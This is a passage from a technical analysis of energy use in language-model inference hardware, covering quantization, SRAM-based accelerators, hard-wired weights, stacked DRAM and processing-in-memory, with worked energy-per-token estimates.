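Storing a number in 8 bits instead of 16 roughly halves the energy of fetching it, because half as many bits have to move. The energy used for arithmetic falls further. A multiplier combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other, so its energy grows roughly with the square of the width. Jouppi and colleagues cite estimates that 8-bit integer multiplication takes a sixth of the energy of 16-bit floating-point multiplication, and that 8-bit integer addition takes a thirteenth of the energy of 16-bit floating-point addition.

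If going to 8 bits halves the energy of a fetch and divides that of a MAC by six, fetching a weight on an H100 would use as much energy as 540 MACs, up from 180. For the reference model with a batch of 32 and 4,000 tokens of context, energy per token would fall from 0.60 to 0.28 J, while the DRAM share would rise from 88% to 96%. The memory share is therefore a poor guide to efficiency here.

Storing numbers in fewer bits also leaves room for larger batches. On two H100s, 16-bit weights leave space for the KV caches of 15 requests with 4,000 tokens each. In 8 bits the weights take 70 GB, and the remaining 90 GB holds 68 such caches even if the caches stay at 16 bits. The energy for reading the weights falls from 0.87 to 0.10 J per token. The smaller weights account for a factor of two, and the larger batch accounts for the rest.

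Measured savings are smaller and sometimes negative. At batch sizes of 8 to 16, Chung and colleagues measured 13% to 56% higher energy use for 8-bit versions of models than for higher-precision versions. At batch sizes of 17 to 64, the 8-bit versions were faster in 11 of 13 comparisons but used less energy in only six. For a mixture-of-experts model with 235 billion weights on eight H100s, the 8-bit version became more efficient at a batch size of 32.

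GPUs can do more 8-bit than 16-bit operations per second, so a small batch leaves more of their 8-bit capacity unused. One large coding model used more energy in 8-bit than in 16-bit at every batch size, but for a different reason. The serving software could not split the 8-bit version's attention work evenly across GPUs, so some of them drew static power while idle.

### Models that fit in SRAM

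When a model serves one request, data can't be reused any further, but designers can reduce the energy of each fetch by spreading the model over enough chips to hold all the weights in SRAM, next to the arithmetic units.

Groq, Cerebras and IBM have built such chips. Groq's original chip has no DRAM and no cache hierarchy, and a compiler plans every movement of data in advance. NVIDIA now sells that chip's successor, the Groq 3, which entered full production in August 2026 (Wheatley, 2026, *Nvidia's dedicated inference accelerator Groq 3 LPX enters full production*). Cerebras makes each chip from an entire silicon wafer. IBM's NorthPole is a research chip with 256 cores, each with its own memory.

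The next table gives the number of chips needed to hold the reference model's 140 GB of weights, and the number needed to hold the KV cache of one request with 128,000 tokens of context.

| Chip | Memory per chip | Chips for the weights | Chips for one long KV cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (HBM) | 80 GB | 2 | 1 |
| Cerebras CS-3 | 44 GB | 4 | 1 |
| Groq 3 | 0.5 GB | 280 | 84 |
| Groq, first generation | 0.23 GB | 609 | 183 |
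| NorthPole | 0.192 GB | 730 | 219 |

NorthPole has another 32 MB of SRAM for data entering and leaving the chip. Storing weights in fewer bits reduces the number of chips needed. Golden and colleagues give a range of 2 to 576 accelerators for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The upper figure must be for the first Groq chip, which has the least memory of those they compared. Together, 576 of these chips hold 132 GB, which is too little to store every weight in 16 bits.

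SRAM access on an A100 was measured at 0.4 to 1.6 pJ per bit. At those energies, reading all the weights from nearby SRAM would take 0.4 to 1.8 J per token, compared with 13.1 J from HBM. The reads would still take 6 to 25 times as much energy as the arithmetic.

*A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration* (DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues, 2025) reports a measured 28,356 tokens a second from 16 NorthPole cards drawing 672 W and running a model with 3 billion 4-bit weights. This is 0.024 J per token, or about 8 pJ per weight, for the cards alone. The B200 in Chung and colleagues' test used 0.209 J per token, or 6.5 pJ per weight, on a model with 32 billion 16-bit weights at a batch size of 128.

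The older NorthPole, made in a 12-nanometre process, therefore roughly matches a modern GPU that shares each fetch among 128 requests. It did so with about 28 users, each receiving a token every millisecond. Its lower precision helped, so the comparison is rough. SRAM seems to save energy mainly when responses are needed too quickly for large batches. This is consistent with modelling by Golden and colleagues, in which the Cerebras system had the best combination of speed and energy at small batches but lost that position as batches grew.

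NorthPole runs larger models less efficiently. DeBole and colleagues' rack holds 288 cards and draws 30 kW. It can run three copies of a model with 8 billion weights, each serving 28 users and sending every user a token every 2.8 milliseconds. The whole rack therefore produces 30,000 tokens a second and uses about 1 J per token. Each copy is spread over a chain of 84 cards, and a user's token occupies only one stage at a time, so 28 users can keep at most about a third of the cards busy. The cards draw less than 55 W each, or under 16 kW in total, so nearly half the rack's power goes to the servers around them.

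The same rack holds only one 70-billion-parameter model. At 30 kW, it would need to generate about 900 tokens a second to match the 33 J per token that Yang and Armour measured on H100s with one request at a time. It would need to generate about 50,000 tokens a second to match the 0.60 J per token estimated for HBM and arithmetic at a batch size of 32.

Speed is easier to demonstrate than efficiency. NVIDIA reports that a rack of 256 Groq 3 chips generated 3,431 tokens a second for a single stream from Gemma 4 31B, with 100,000 tokens of context. Even reading all 31 billion weights for every token, at one byte each, would use about 106 TB a second, or 0.3% of the rack's SRAM bandwidth. NVIDIA attributes the result largely to fast, pre-planned communication between chips. That fits this estimate, since memory bandwidth was no longer the limit.

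### Sending data across a wafer and between chips

When a model is split over many chips, data has to move between them. If each chip holds complete layers, only activations cross, and the reference model needs 8,192 of them per token at each boundary. Four Cerebras wafers have three such boundaries, so 49 KB crosses between wafers for each token. Even if moving each bit took as much energy as an HBM access, this would add only about 5 microjoules per token, while generating the token takes joules. Groq's system splits each layer across chips to gain speed, which requires far more crossings.

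Golden and colleagues measured the energy of communication directly and report that sending data 161 millimetres across a Cerebras wafer took 34,454 times less energy per byte than sending it through an H100 system, and 2.74 times less than sending it between Groq chips. The H100 ratio probably doesn't reflect a real difference in energy per byte, because the formula they print divides power by time instead of multiplying them.

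The energy needed to move data along wires gives another reason for doubt. At about 0.03 pJ per bit per millimetre, moving a byte across 161 millimetres of wafer takes roughly 40 pJ. If an H100 system used 34,454 times as much energy per byte, sending 100 GB a second would take 140 kW, which is 200 times one GPU's power limit. Keeping traffic on one piece of silicon surely saves energy, but this experiment does not establish how much.

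### Idle power

The Cerebras system draws 80% of its rated maximum power when idle, compared with 20% for a GPU. This is a serious drawback when demand is low, even if some of that power goes to other equipment in the rack.

If a system is busy for a fraction *u* of the time and its idle power is a fraction *i* of its busy power, its energy per token rises by a factor of

1 + *i* × (1 − *u*) / *u*

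For a Cerebras system that is busy 34% of the time, the factor is about 2.6. An H100 draws about 55% of its maximum power in decode, so *i* is about 0.36 and the factor is 1.7. Golden and colleagues calculate that at a 34% duty cycle, the Cerebras system uses as much energy per token as a cluster of 32 H100s. Below that, the GPUs are more efficient. A service with little traffic at night could easily fall below 34%, unless the operator runs other work on the wafers.

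### Why Cerebras plans to stack DRAM

Cerebras already uses the largest chip that a standard wafer allows. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) explains that logic and memory fill the whole wafer, so more SRAM would mean fewer arithmetic units. Smaller transistors add little memory capacity. According to 虎嗅's *Cerebras上市市值600亿美元，晶圆级芯片对赌蒸馏速度* (2026), a commentary from a Chinese business site, SRAM takes up half of the current wafer, and its density did not improve between the 5- and 3-nanometre processes. On those figures, an all-SRAM wafer would hold 88 GB, still too little for the reference model in 16 bits.

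Ordinary DRAM beside the wafer cannot make up the difference during decode. The same commentary gives the wafer's external bandwidth as 150 GB a second, so reading 140 GB for each token would take almost a second.

The company therefore plans to stack DRAM directly on the wafer in its CS-6 system, two generations away. It says this will keep its speed advantage and reduce the silicon area of each system. The plan implies that memory capacity is the main constraint, since reading stacked DRAM is unlikely to take less energy than reading SRAM beside the arithmetic units.

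Groq's design has also moved away from relying on SRAM alone. NVIDIA lists 12 TB of DDR5 memory alongside 128 GB of SRAM in each Groq 3 rack. For the largest models, NVIDIA recommends keeping attention and the KV cache on GPUs and using the Groq chips for the blocks that process each token separately. Ma and Patterson had already concluded in January 2026 that SRAM alone was insufficient because language models had outgrown it.

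### Weights fixed in the wiring

A model's weights do not change while it is in use, so designers could build them into a chip's circuits instead of storing them in rewritable memory. The start-up Taalas has made such a chip for a small Llama model. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (Li, 2025) proposes a design in older 28-nanometre technology and explains why fixed weights allow smaller multipliers. To multiply by 7, a circuit can shift the input three places, which multiplies it by 8, and subtract the input once. Shifting takes only wires, so a multiplier for a known weight needs a few adders at most, and a weight of zero needs no circuitry.

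In Li's model, one operation takes 4.05 pJ on the hard-wired chip, compared with 201 pJ on a GPU with 8-bit numbers. The GPU figure includes 160 pJ for fetching the weight from DRAM and 40 pJ for on-chip wires, and it assumes that the GPU uses each fetched weight for only one MAC. If a batch of 32 shared the energy for both, the GPU would need about 7 pJ per operation, and the hard-wired chip's advantage would shrink from about fiftyfold to less than twofold. Wires account for 4.0 of the hard-wired chip's 4.05 pJ, so data movement still takes almost all of its energy.

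A host processor computes attention for Li's chip and keeps the KV cache in ordinary DRAM, so the chip draws 1.1 W but the whole system draws 7 to 12 W. At the 20 tokens a second Li assumes, the system uses 0.35 to 0.6 J per token for a model with 7 billion weights. The B200 in Chung and colleagues' test used 0.209 J per token on a model more than four times as large.

The silicon area is also uncertain. Li estimates that the 7-billion-weight model needs 3,680 mm² split over 8 chips, or 7,885 mm² over 18 chips if the wiring takes more room. The lower estimate is only 10% above the area of the stored bits alone. *BitROM* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) states that computing inside read-only memory takes more than 100,000 mm² for a 7-billion-weight model, even in advanced processes. Its design avoids this by using weights with three possible values and fitting two of them into each transistor.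 Scaled up tenfold, Li's estimates give 80 to 180 chips for the reference model with 4-bit weights.

*Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025) projects that a chip with the model's weights encoded in its metal layers would be 1,047 times as energy-efficient as an H100. Even if the baseline is the 470 pJ per MAC that H100s use when serving one request at a time, this implies 0.45 pJ per MAC for the entire system, about a ninth of Li's estimate for the chip alone. Such a chip also could not run any other model, which matters when developers replace their models every few months.

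### The ceiling for the reference case

The ceiling formula gives the most that the reference case could gain from these designs. Replacing HBM access at 11.68 pJ per bit with SRAM reads at 1.6 pJ per bit cuts the energy of memory access by a factor of 7.3. The first two rows include only HBM access and arithmetic, while the last two use the measured power of H100s running 70-billion-parameter models.

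| Case | HBM share | Gain with SRAM reads | Gain if reads took no energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated, batch of 1 | 99% | 7.1 | 182 |
| Calculated, batch of 32 | 88% | 4.2 | 8.3 |
| Measured, eight GPUs, batch of 1 | 40% | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Measured, four GPUs, batch of 32 | 42% | 1.6 | 1.7 |

The measured rows give a better estimate for a GPU if its HBM is replaced with SRAM and nothing else changes. A chip designed around SRAM can gain more, because faster decoding also cuts static energy per token. If decoding ran ten times as fast on the same static power, the gain for eight GPUs serving one request would rise from 1.5 to about 2.7. This assumes the chip has other requests to serve in the time saved.

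Hard-wiring the weights avoids even the SRAM reads, but the KV cache changes with every token and has to stay in rewritable memory. For one request with 4,000 tokens of context and the cache still in HBM, removing the weight reads cuts the calculated energy from 13.28 to about 0.2 J per token, nearly 70 times less. With 128,000 tokens, reading the cache alone takes 3.9 J per token, and the total falls only from 17.1 to 4.0 J.

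## Bringing DRAM closer and computing beside its banks

Neither SRAM nor hard-wired weights can replace DRAM in most systems, but designers can reduce how far its data travels. They can place the DRAM closer to the processor or put arithmetic units inside the DRAM chips so that most of the data never leaves them.

### Board, package and stack

Ralph Wittig of AMD Research compared the energy use of DRAM in three positions in slides that Stanford published from a January 2026 meeting. DRAM on the circuit board takes about 12 pJ per bit, HBM in the processor's package about 3.5, and DRAM bonded directly to the processor about 0.2. The first two figures are close to the 10.0 pJ per bit that Karfakis and colleagues use for GDDR7 on a board and the 3.44 that Adiletta and colleagues use for HBM3e. The third must leave something out, since opening a row of cells alone takes 0.18 pJ per bit. It probably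 covers only the connection between the two dies.

The savings come from shorter wires. According to Wittig's slides, data movement, most of it horizontal, accounts for up to 90% of an HBM stack's power. When the DRAM is stacked on the processor, connections can cover the whole face of the die instead of a central strip, so a bit can leave the DRAM close to the bank that stores it.

HBM is also expensive. According to ServeTheHome's *Micron Evolving Memory Architectures for AI at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), HBM3E takes about three times as much silicon as DDR5 for the same capacity. A package with eight HBM4 stacks of 12 layers can contain more than eight times as much memory silicon as processor silicon.

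### HBM with less capacity

An HBM stack delivers its full bandwidth with only one active bank in each group of four. The other banks, the extra cells in each bank and the extra layers add capacity but no bandwidth, and they lengthen the wires that the data must cross. Adiletta and colleagues propose a stack that leaves out most of these banks, cells and layers.

| | HBM3e stack | Proposed stack |
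|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 48 GB | 0.77 GB |
| Bandwidth | 1,280 GB/s | 256 GB/s |
| Time to read the whole stack | 38 ms | 3 ms |
| Energy per bit | 3.44 pJ | 1.45 pJ |
| Relative price per GB | 1 | 1.8 |

The idea suits operators who buy HBM for its speed. To produce a token every millisecond for a single user, the reference model needs to read 140 TB a second, which takes 110 HBM3e stacks. The weights fill less than 3% of the roughly 5,300 GB those stacks hold. With the proposed memory, 183 stacks would hold the weights, deliver a token every 3 milliseconds, and use 1.6 J per token instead of 3.9 J.

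The rest of the proposal, the RPU, surrounds these stacks with many small processor chips. Memory connects along a chip's edges, and many small chips have more total edge than one large chip. The RPU has about 600 mm of edge, against 60 mm on an H100, for the same area of processor silicon. In simulation, the RPU ran a 405-billion-parameter Llama model with up to 18.6 times the throughput of H100s with the same power limit. The memory uses only 2.4 times less energy per bit, so most of that gain must come from elsewhere, such as the bandwidth that H100s leave unused. Nobody has built the RPU or its memory, and the energy figures come from a model based on published floorplans.

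### DRAM bonded to the processor

The start-up d-Matrix goes further with Raptor, an accelerator that stacks one processor die on one DRAM die. ServeTheHome's *d-Matrix Raptor 3D-DRAM Accelerator for Generative Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) gives the energy of the link between the dies as 0.37 pJ per bit, and an earlier test chip achieved 0.35 pJ per bit. At the design's bandwidth of 100 TB per second, the link would draw 296 W, while HBM at 2.4 pJ per bit would draw 1.92 kW.

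d-Matrix claims an even larger advantage, 2.96 milliwatts for each GB per second against 40 for HBM, a factor of 13.5. Converted to energy per bit, these are 0.37 and 5 pJ. The lower figure covers only the link, while the higher one is the top of the company's range for HBM4 with chip-level energy included. A full read from stacked DRAM also has to open the row and move the bit a short way across the die. If the bit travels one millimetre, Adiletta and colleagues' figures for these steps bring the total to about 0.75 pJ, which is still far less than HBM uses.

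Before sending a block of data over the link, Raptor compares it with the previous block and inverts every bit if that would cause fewer wires to switch. One extra bit per block records whether the block was inverted. d-Matrix expects this to save 20% of the link's power, or about 60 W.

Heat is the main difficulty with stacking. DRAM cells leak charge faster when they are hot, and the processor, the hottest part of the system, is also the closest to them. A cell in Raptor's memory holds its data for 32 milliseconds at 85°C but only 4 at 105°C, so the chip has to refresh it eight times as often at the higher temperature. d-Matrix says the more frequent refreshing takes only 1.37% of the bandwidth with its layout, and that liquid cooling can keep the DRAM under 100°C if the processor draws no more than 0.5 W per square millimetre.

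Bonding the dies also makes manufacturing faults matter more, because a fault in either die can ruin both. Raptor's DRAM die has 840 banks, including 72 spares that can replace faulty banks anywhere on the die.

A single layer of DRAM limits capacity. Each Raptor card holds 32 GB, so the reference model would need five cards to store its weights in 16 bits. Taller stacks would hold more but make cooling harder, even in ordinary HBM, where the processor sits beside the memory. *삼성전자 '생각하는 메모리' vs SK하이닉스 '식히는 HBM'* (권, 2026) reports that SK hynix is adding a cooling path to its HBM, which the company says lowers thermal resistance by more than 30%. Tom's Hardware's *Samsung reveals three-phase HBM roadmap that puts logic and compute inside memory* (2026) reports that Samsung also plans to put DRAM on top of the processor eventually. Cerebras plans to do the same with its wafers.

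### Memory type, batch size and power limits

In their simulations comparing HBM with GDDR7, Karfakis and colleagues also tested LPDDR5X behind a switch, with the same bandwidth and 640 GB per GPU. They simulated Qwen3-235B with 4,000-token prompts and 1,000-token answers.

| Speed per user | Most efficient memory | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Above 20 tokens a second | HBM | Batches are small for all three, so energy per bit decides |
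| 6 to 20 tokens a second | GDDR7 | It has room for larger batches than HBM |
| Below 6 tokens a second | LPDDR5X | The other two run out of capacity |

At high speed, HBM produced only 25% to 29% more tokens per joule than LPDDR5X, even though LPDDR5X uses 1.83 times as much energy per bit. Its lead over GDDR7 was about half as large. Both results imply that HBM access took roughly a third of the total energy, close to the 40% estimated for real H100s in decode. At that share, even a large change in energy per bit has a limited effect on the total, and a larger batch can easily outweigh that effect.

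Their second study put DRAM on top of a processor the size of an A100. They limited its power to 250 W, instead of the A100's 400 W, to keep the heat per square millimetre at the level of the original package. With the A100's arithmetic circuits unchanged, the best stacked design decoded 1.85 times as fast as the A100 but trained only 1.17 times as fast. At 200 W it decoded 1.44 times as fast, but training slowed to 0.93 times the A100's speed. Training reuses each number it fetches many times, so it gains little from fetches that use less energy, and the lower power limit leaves less power for arithmetic. The training speedup rose to 1.47 when the stacked chip also had a newer generation of logic with twice the speed and half the energy per operation.

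These gains are in speed. The energy gain depends on how much power the A100 draws. If the A100 drew its full 400 W, the stacked chip would decode about three times as many tokens per joule. GPUs tend to draw 50% to 60% of their limit in decode, which would reduce the advantage to 1.5 to 1.8 times if the stacked chip drew its full 250 W. The result also depends on cooling. d-Matrix's limit of 0.5 W per square millimetre would allow a chip of this size about 410 W.

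### A multiplication beside the banks

Processing-in-memory (PIM) leaves the weights in place and sends the activations to them. For example, the layer with weights 2 and 1 in its top row, 3 and 4 in its bottom row, and inputs 5 and 6 could be split across two DRAM banks, each with its own arithmetic unit. One bank would hold the top row and the other the bottom row.

1. The processor sends 5 and 6 to both banks at once.
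2. Each bank opens its row of cells and reads its two weights.
3. The first unit computes 2 × 5 + 1 × 6 = 16, and the second computes 3 × 5 + 4 × 6 = 39.
4. The processor reads the two sums.

The four weights stay in the memory, but two inputs and two sums cross the interface, so a layer this small gains nothing. For a layer with *n* inputs and *n* outputs, *n*² weights stay in place and 2*n* other numbers move. With 8,192 inputs and outputs and 8-bit weights, 67 MB of weights stay in the memory, while 8 KB of inputs and 33 KB of four-byte sums cross the interface.

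The weights no longer travel through the long wires across the DRAM die, the link to the processor, the memory controller, the L2 cache or the wires between the processor's cores. According to Wittig's slides, this reduces the energy of an access by an estimated more than 85% compared with HBM2. Applying that reduction to the H100's 11.68 pJ per bit would leave less than 1.8 pJ.

The DRAM has to open every row of weights for each multiplication, whether the arithmetic happens in a GPU or beside the bank. At 1 KB per row, the 67 MB of weights fill 65,536 rows. Row activation accounts for a small share of the energy of an HBM read, but a large share once the data no longer travels over most of the wires.

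*LogPIM* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows how much extra activations can matter. It simulates units that store numbers as logarithms, which turns multiplication into addition and makes the circuits smaller. Converting the products back requires a lookup table, which was stored in a DRAM row. In the simplest version, each bank repeatedly closed its row of weights to open the table row, then reopened the weights. This version used 3.56 times as much energy as Samsung's design and took twice as long. Keeping the table row open in one bank while a neighbouring bank supplied the weights reduced energy use to 34% below Samsung's.

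### Chips from Samsung, SK hynix and UPMEM

Samsung announced HBM-PIM in 2021 and claimed that it would more than double system performance and cut energy use by over 70%. TechInsights' *Samsung Demos In-Memory Processing* describes a stack of eight DRAM dies in which the bottom four have 32 processing units each, one for every pair of banks. Each unit works on 16 numbers at a time, according to *RED-PIM* (2026). Kang and colleagues give a clock speed of 250 MHz, at which the 128 units in a stack can together read about 1 TB of weights per second.

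Samsung tested these stacks on real processors. Its 2021 paper, *Hardware Architecture and Software Stack for PIM Based on Commercial DRAM Technology*, reports that individual neural-network operations ran 11.2 times as fast, memory-bound applications ran 3.5 times as fast, and the system was 3.2 times as energy-efficient.

In later slides, Samsung (2023) reports that an AMD MI100 GPU with HBM-PIM ran GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model, more than twice as fast and with about twice the system energy efficiency. eeNews Europe's *Samsung boosts AI in-memory processing with CXL* reports that a cluster of 96 such GPUs more than doubled its average performance and cut its energy use by more than half.

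In each of these tests, speed and energy efficiency rose by about the same factor, so the systems drew about the same average power but finished sooner. The tests do not show how much of the energy saving came from shorter wires and how much from drawing static power for less time. Samsung makes the memory, and no independent laboratory contributed to these results.

Samsung's newer product puts the units in LPDDR5X, the low-power DRAM in phones and laptops. ServeTheHome's *Samsung LPDDR5X-PIM at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) describes how the chip multiplies weights by activations. The processor broadcasts activations to small registers in all 16 banks. Each bank then reads its weights 32 bytes at a time and feeds them to a tree of multipliers and adders, and the sums collect in another register. The units then write the sums back to DRAM, and the chip returns to its ordinary mode so the processor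 can read them.

Inside a package, the units can read weights at 614 GB a second, eight times as fast as a processor can read them from outside. Samsung ran Llama 3.1 8B with 4-bit weights on its own accelerator chip. The chip generated 81.3 tokens a second with the new memory and 27.0 with ordinary LPDDR5X, a threefold gain. The full run was only 2.3 times as fast, presumably because it includes reading the prompt. By Amdahl's law, reading weights eight times as fast would produce the threefold gain if those reads had taken about 76% of the decoding time. Samsung's published results cover speed but not energy.

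The company also has a simulator for this memory. Cha, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *LP5X-PIM Sim*, found that matrix-vector multiplication alone ran up to 6.2 times as fast as the processor could read the weights. Real systems must sometimes pause between blocks of work to keep commands in order. With a pause of 150 nanoseconds, the speedup stayed above 5 for most number formats but fell to 4.1 for the format that splits the matrix into the smallest blocks.

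SK hynix makes a similar design called AiM, which uses GDDR6, a type of memory used in graphics cards. *Sangam* (Kiyawat, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes it as having a small matrix-vector unit in each bank and a shared SRAM buffer on each die. SK hynix has built a prototype accelerator card, AiMX, from these chips. One AiM chip performs about 1 trillion FLOPs a second and holds 8 gigabits, so the reference model's weights would fill 140 chips.

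The French company UPMEM sells memory modules with small general-purpose processors inside the DRAM chips. *Benchmarking Memory-Centric Computing Systems* (2021) notes that researchers had explored computing in memory for more than 50 years before such hardware reached the market. University researchers compared two UPMEM systems, with 640 and 2,556 processors, against conventional CPUs and GPUs on a range of memory-bound programs. UPMEM's processors handle simple integer operations such as addition well but multiply slowly. The tests are therefore a poor guide to performance on language models, whose computation is mostly multiplication.

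### Simulated language models

The largest claimed gains come from simulations. Sangam, a design by Kiyawat and colleagues, keeps the memory banks on DRAM dies but moves the arithmetic to a separate die made in a process suited to logic. In their simulations of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, Sangam decoded 6.4 times as fast as two H100s and finished whole requests 2.8 times as fast. For a smaller Llama model, it used about a tenth as much energy as an H100 in most tests.

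Even in Sangam, arithmetic and communication together use only 5% to 20% of the energy, and opening and reading DRAM rows uses nearly all of the rest. In each chip, reading from all the banks draws 1.74 W, while the logic draws 0.19 W. PIM removes most of the distance between the cells and the arithmetic, but the chip still reads every weight and every cached number once for each token.

Prefill benefits much less, because it reuses weights so often that a GPU is already efficient. Sangam produced its first token later than an H100 did when a single prompt had more than 256 tokens, or when each prompt in a batch of eight had more than 32. Kiyawat and colleagues suggest that a GPU could process long prompts and leave decoding to the memory.

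Static power can remove much of the gain from PIM. In *On Design Principles for Efficient Heterogeneous DRAM-PIM-GPU Systems*, Lammie, Benmeziane and colleagues (2026) simulated A100s that send only their attention calculations to PIM. For a 70-billion-parameter model with 28 requests in a batch, the combination was 2.01 times as efficient as GPUs alone without counting static power, and 1.63 times as efficient when static power was included. The figure ranged from 1.35 to 2.09 depending on how much power they assumed an idle GPU draws. In a larger batch, static power made up 66% to 69% of the total, partly because the GPU keeps drawing power while it waits for the memory.

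With one request at a time, the simulated system was no more efficient than the GPUs. This may be because it computes only attention in memory and leaves the weights on the GPU. In the reference case, with 4,000 tokens of context and a single request, reading the KV cache takes less than 1% of the calculated energy. The PIM system also stored its cache in 8 bits, while the GPU baseline seems to have used 16, so some of the gain at larger batches may come from the number format.

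### Logic made in a DRAM process

DRAM factories optimize their transistors to hold charge rather than to switch quickly. Kiyawat and colleagues estimate that a logic circuit made in a DRAM process takes up ten times the area of the same circuit in a logic process and runs at a slower clock speed. Published designs give up 25% to 75% of their memory density to make room for processing logic. HBM-PIM loses half the capacity of each die that has processing units, so a stack of eight dies holds 6 GB instead of 8 GB. The smaller units that Kang and colleagues propose would recover about 0.6 GB.

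The small units also limit which calculations PIM can speed up. A GPU benefits when several query heads share each number in the KV cache, as in Llama 3 70B, but a simple unit may not have enough multipliers to process data as fast as its bank supplies it. Yu and colleagues simulated an earlier PIM design on a model in which 16 heads share each entry. Sharing reduced memory traffic 16-fold, but attention took as long as before because arithmetic had become the bottleneck.

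Yu and colleagues' design, AMMA, puts the arithmetic in the base die, the logic chip at the bottom of each HBM stack. From HBM4 on, manufacturers make this die in advanced logic processes, so it has room for much larger arithmetic units, and the DRAM loses no capacity. The data still have to travel down through the stack. AMMA replaces the GPU with 16 such stacks and, in simulation, computes attention with 6.9 times less energy than an H100.

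That result may be optimistic. The H100 in the test used about 29 pJ per bit read. Dividing this by 6.9 leaves 4.2 pJ per bit for the whole system, compared with 3.4 pJ for reading an HBM3e stack alone. If both systems read the same data, AMMA would have to do all its arithmetic, communication and control with less than 1 pJ per bit, unless its memory is more efficient than HBM3e.

### Data layout and programming

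An ordinary memory controller spreads neighbouring addresses across many channels and banks so that the processor can read them in parallel. But a PIM unit can use only the data in its own bank, so it needs a complete piece of the matrix there. Kevin Skadron, who co-wrote Sangam, warns in slides that rearranging data to suit the memory can cancel the benefit of PIM.

Weights are the easiest data to arrange in the banks because they never change, so software can arrange them once, when it loads the model. Samsung's software divides the weight matrix into tiles that match the size of the registers and places them in the banks in advance. In Cha and colleagues' simulations, dividing small matrices by column as well as by row made multiplication up to 1.65 times as fast, because more of the units were in use. The KV cache is harder to arrange because every new token adds entries to it.

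Data layout also explains much of Kang and colleagues' speedup. Their use of logarithmic arithmetic saved area and energy but did not make the design faster. The logarithmic design was 1.68 times as fast as HBM-PIM, while ordinary 16-bit arithmetic with the same data layout was 1.69 times as fast.

Controllers cause a second problem because they reorder requests to save time, while a PIM unit may depend on a fixed order. Samsung derives each operand's position from the address of the request, so the order does not affect the result. Tom's Hardware reports that this lets LPDDR5X-PIM work with ordinary controllers. Samsung has also fitted a PIM unit to every bank of LPDDR5X-PIM, whereas it had to remove banks from HBM-PIM to make room for the units.

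Buyers may still hesitate to rely on one supplier for both memory and computation. Hoshik Kim of SK hynix, speaking at the same meeting as Wittig, named "a chicken-and-egg problem" as one of the underrated obstacles to new kinds of memory. Chip makers will not design for memory that is not yet on sale, and memory makers are reluctant to mass-produce it without customers. Samsung hopes that an industry standard for the next generation, LPDDR6-PIM, will help. Samsung may also become its own first customer. In *Samsung’s 4nm GAIA Could Mark First PIM Commercialization in AI PCs* (2026), TrendForce expects the company to use LPDDR5X-PIM with a PC chip that could enter mass production as early as 2027.

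### The reference case with closer memory

Batching changes which of these designs saves the most energy. A simple PIM unit has almost no room to hold several requests' inputs and sums, so it reads the weights again for each request, while a GPU reads them once per batch. If PIM cuts the energy of each access by 85%, reading the reference model's weights takes about 2 J per token at any batch size, compared with 13.1 J divided by the batch size for a GPU with HBM. The GPU uses less energy on weights once the batch exceeds about seven requests, but PIM still saves energy on the KV cache at any batch size.

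The next table gives the calculated energy of memory access and arithmetic, in joules per token, with 4,000 tokens of context. The first stacked-DRAM row replaces only the energy of the HBM stack, using Karfakis and colleagues' split for the A100, and keeps the GPU's on-chip overhead. The second row assumes 0.75 pJ per bit for the whole path. A real chip would fall between the two.

| Design | Batch of 1 | Batch of 8 | Batch of 32 |
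|---|---|---|---|
| GPU with HBM | 13.28 | 1.83 | 0.60 |
| Stacked DRAM, same on-chip overhead | 9.4 | 1.3 | 0.45 |
| Stacked DRAM, no on-chip overhead | 0.92 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| PIM for weights and KV cache | 2.05 | 2.05 | 2.05 |
| PIM for the KV cache only | 13.17 | 1.73 | 0.50 |

The potential gain is smaller for the GPUs that have been measured, because HBM access took only about 40% of their energy. In Yang and Armour's test with one request at a time, cutting HBM access energy by 85% would make the GPUs 1.5 times as efficient. If decoding also became three times as fast, as in Samsung's LPDDR5X-PIM test, static energy would fall too, and the GPUs would be about 2.2 times as efficient. Samsung measured about a twofold gain with GPT-J on its modified MI100.

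On a busy server, the energy that processing-in-memory (PIM) can save depends mostly on context length. In the four-GPU test by Adiletta and colleagues, 32 requests had prompts of 16,000 tokens. Assuming a 16-bit KV cache, the cache made up about 70% of the data read for each token, and reading it took roughly 30% of the GPUs' energy. Moving only the cache to PIM would make the system about 1.3 times as energy-efficient. At 128,000 tokens of context, PIM would cut the energy of reading the cache from 3.9 J per token to about 0.6 J.

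## Multiplying inside SRAM arrays

A processing unit beside a DRAM bank still reads its weights before multiplying them. In-memory computing combines the two steps by multiplying inside the memory array, which adds up many products and outputs only the total. Engineers have tried this in many kinds of memory, including resistive and phase-change cells. *Investigating Energy Bounds of Analog Compute-in-Memory with Local Normalization* (Rojkov, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) reports that most practical designs now use SRAM, which is reliable and easy to manufacture.

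### Many rows at once

An ordinary SRAM read raises one wordline and returns one bit from each column. If the weights for one output occupy 256 rows, computing that output takes 256 reads. Each read charges the bitlines again and sends the bits to a multiplier outside the array. On an A100, reading an 8-bit weight from a core's SRAM takes 3 to 13 pJ, while using it in one 8-bit MAC takes roughly 0.2 pJ.

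An in-memory array raises many wordlines at once, and each wordline carries one bit of an activation. A cell adds to its column's total only if its stored bit and input bit are both 1, so it multiplies the two bits. The weights stay in place, as in the TPU's systolic array, but an SRAM cell is far smaller than a TPU multiplier, so the same area can hold many more weights.

The two-input layer's first output, 2 × 5 + 1 × 6 = 16, can be computed from single-bit products. In binary, the weights 2 and 1 are 10 and 01, so they fill two rows and two columns. The inputs 5 and 6 are 101 and 110 and enter one bit at a time, highest bit first.

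| Step | Input bits | Left column (stores 1, 0) | Right column (stores 0, 1) | Columns combined | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 × 1 + 1 = 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 and 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 × 0 + 1 = 1 | 2 × 3 + 1 = 7 |
| 3 | 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 × 1 + 0 = 2 | 2 × 7 + 2 = 16 |

Digital and analog arrays both follow this scheme, but they find the column totals in different ways.

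### Adding with gates or with charge

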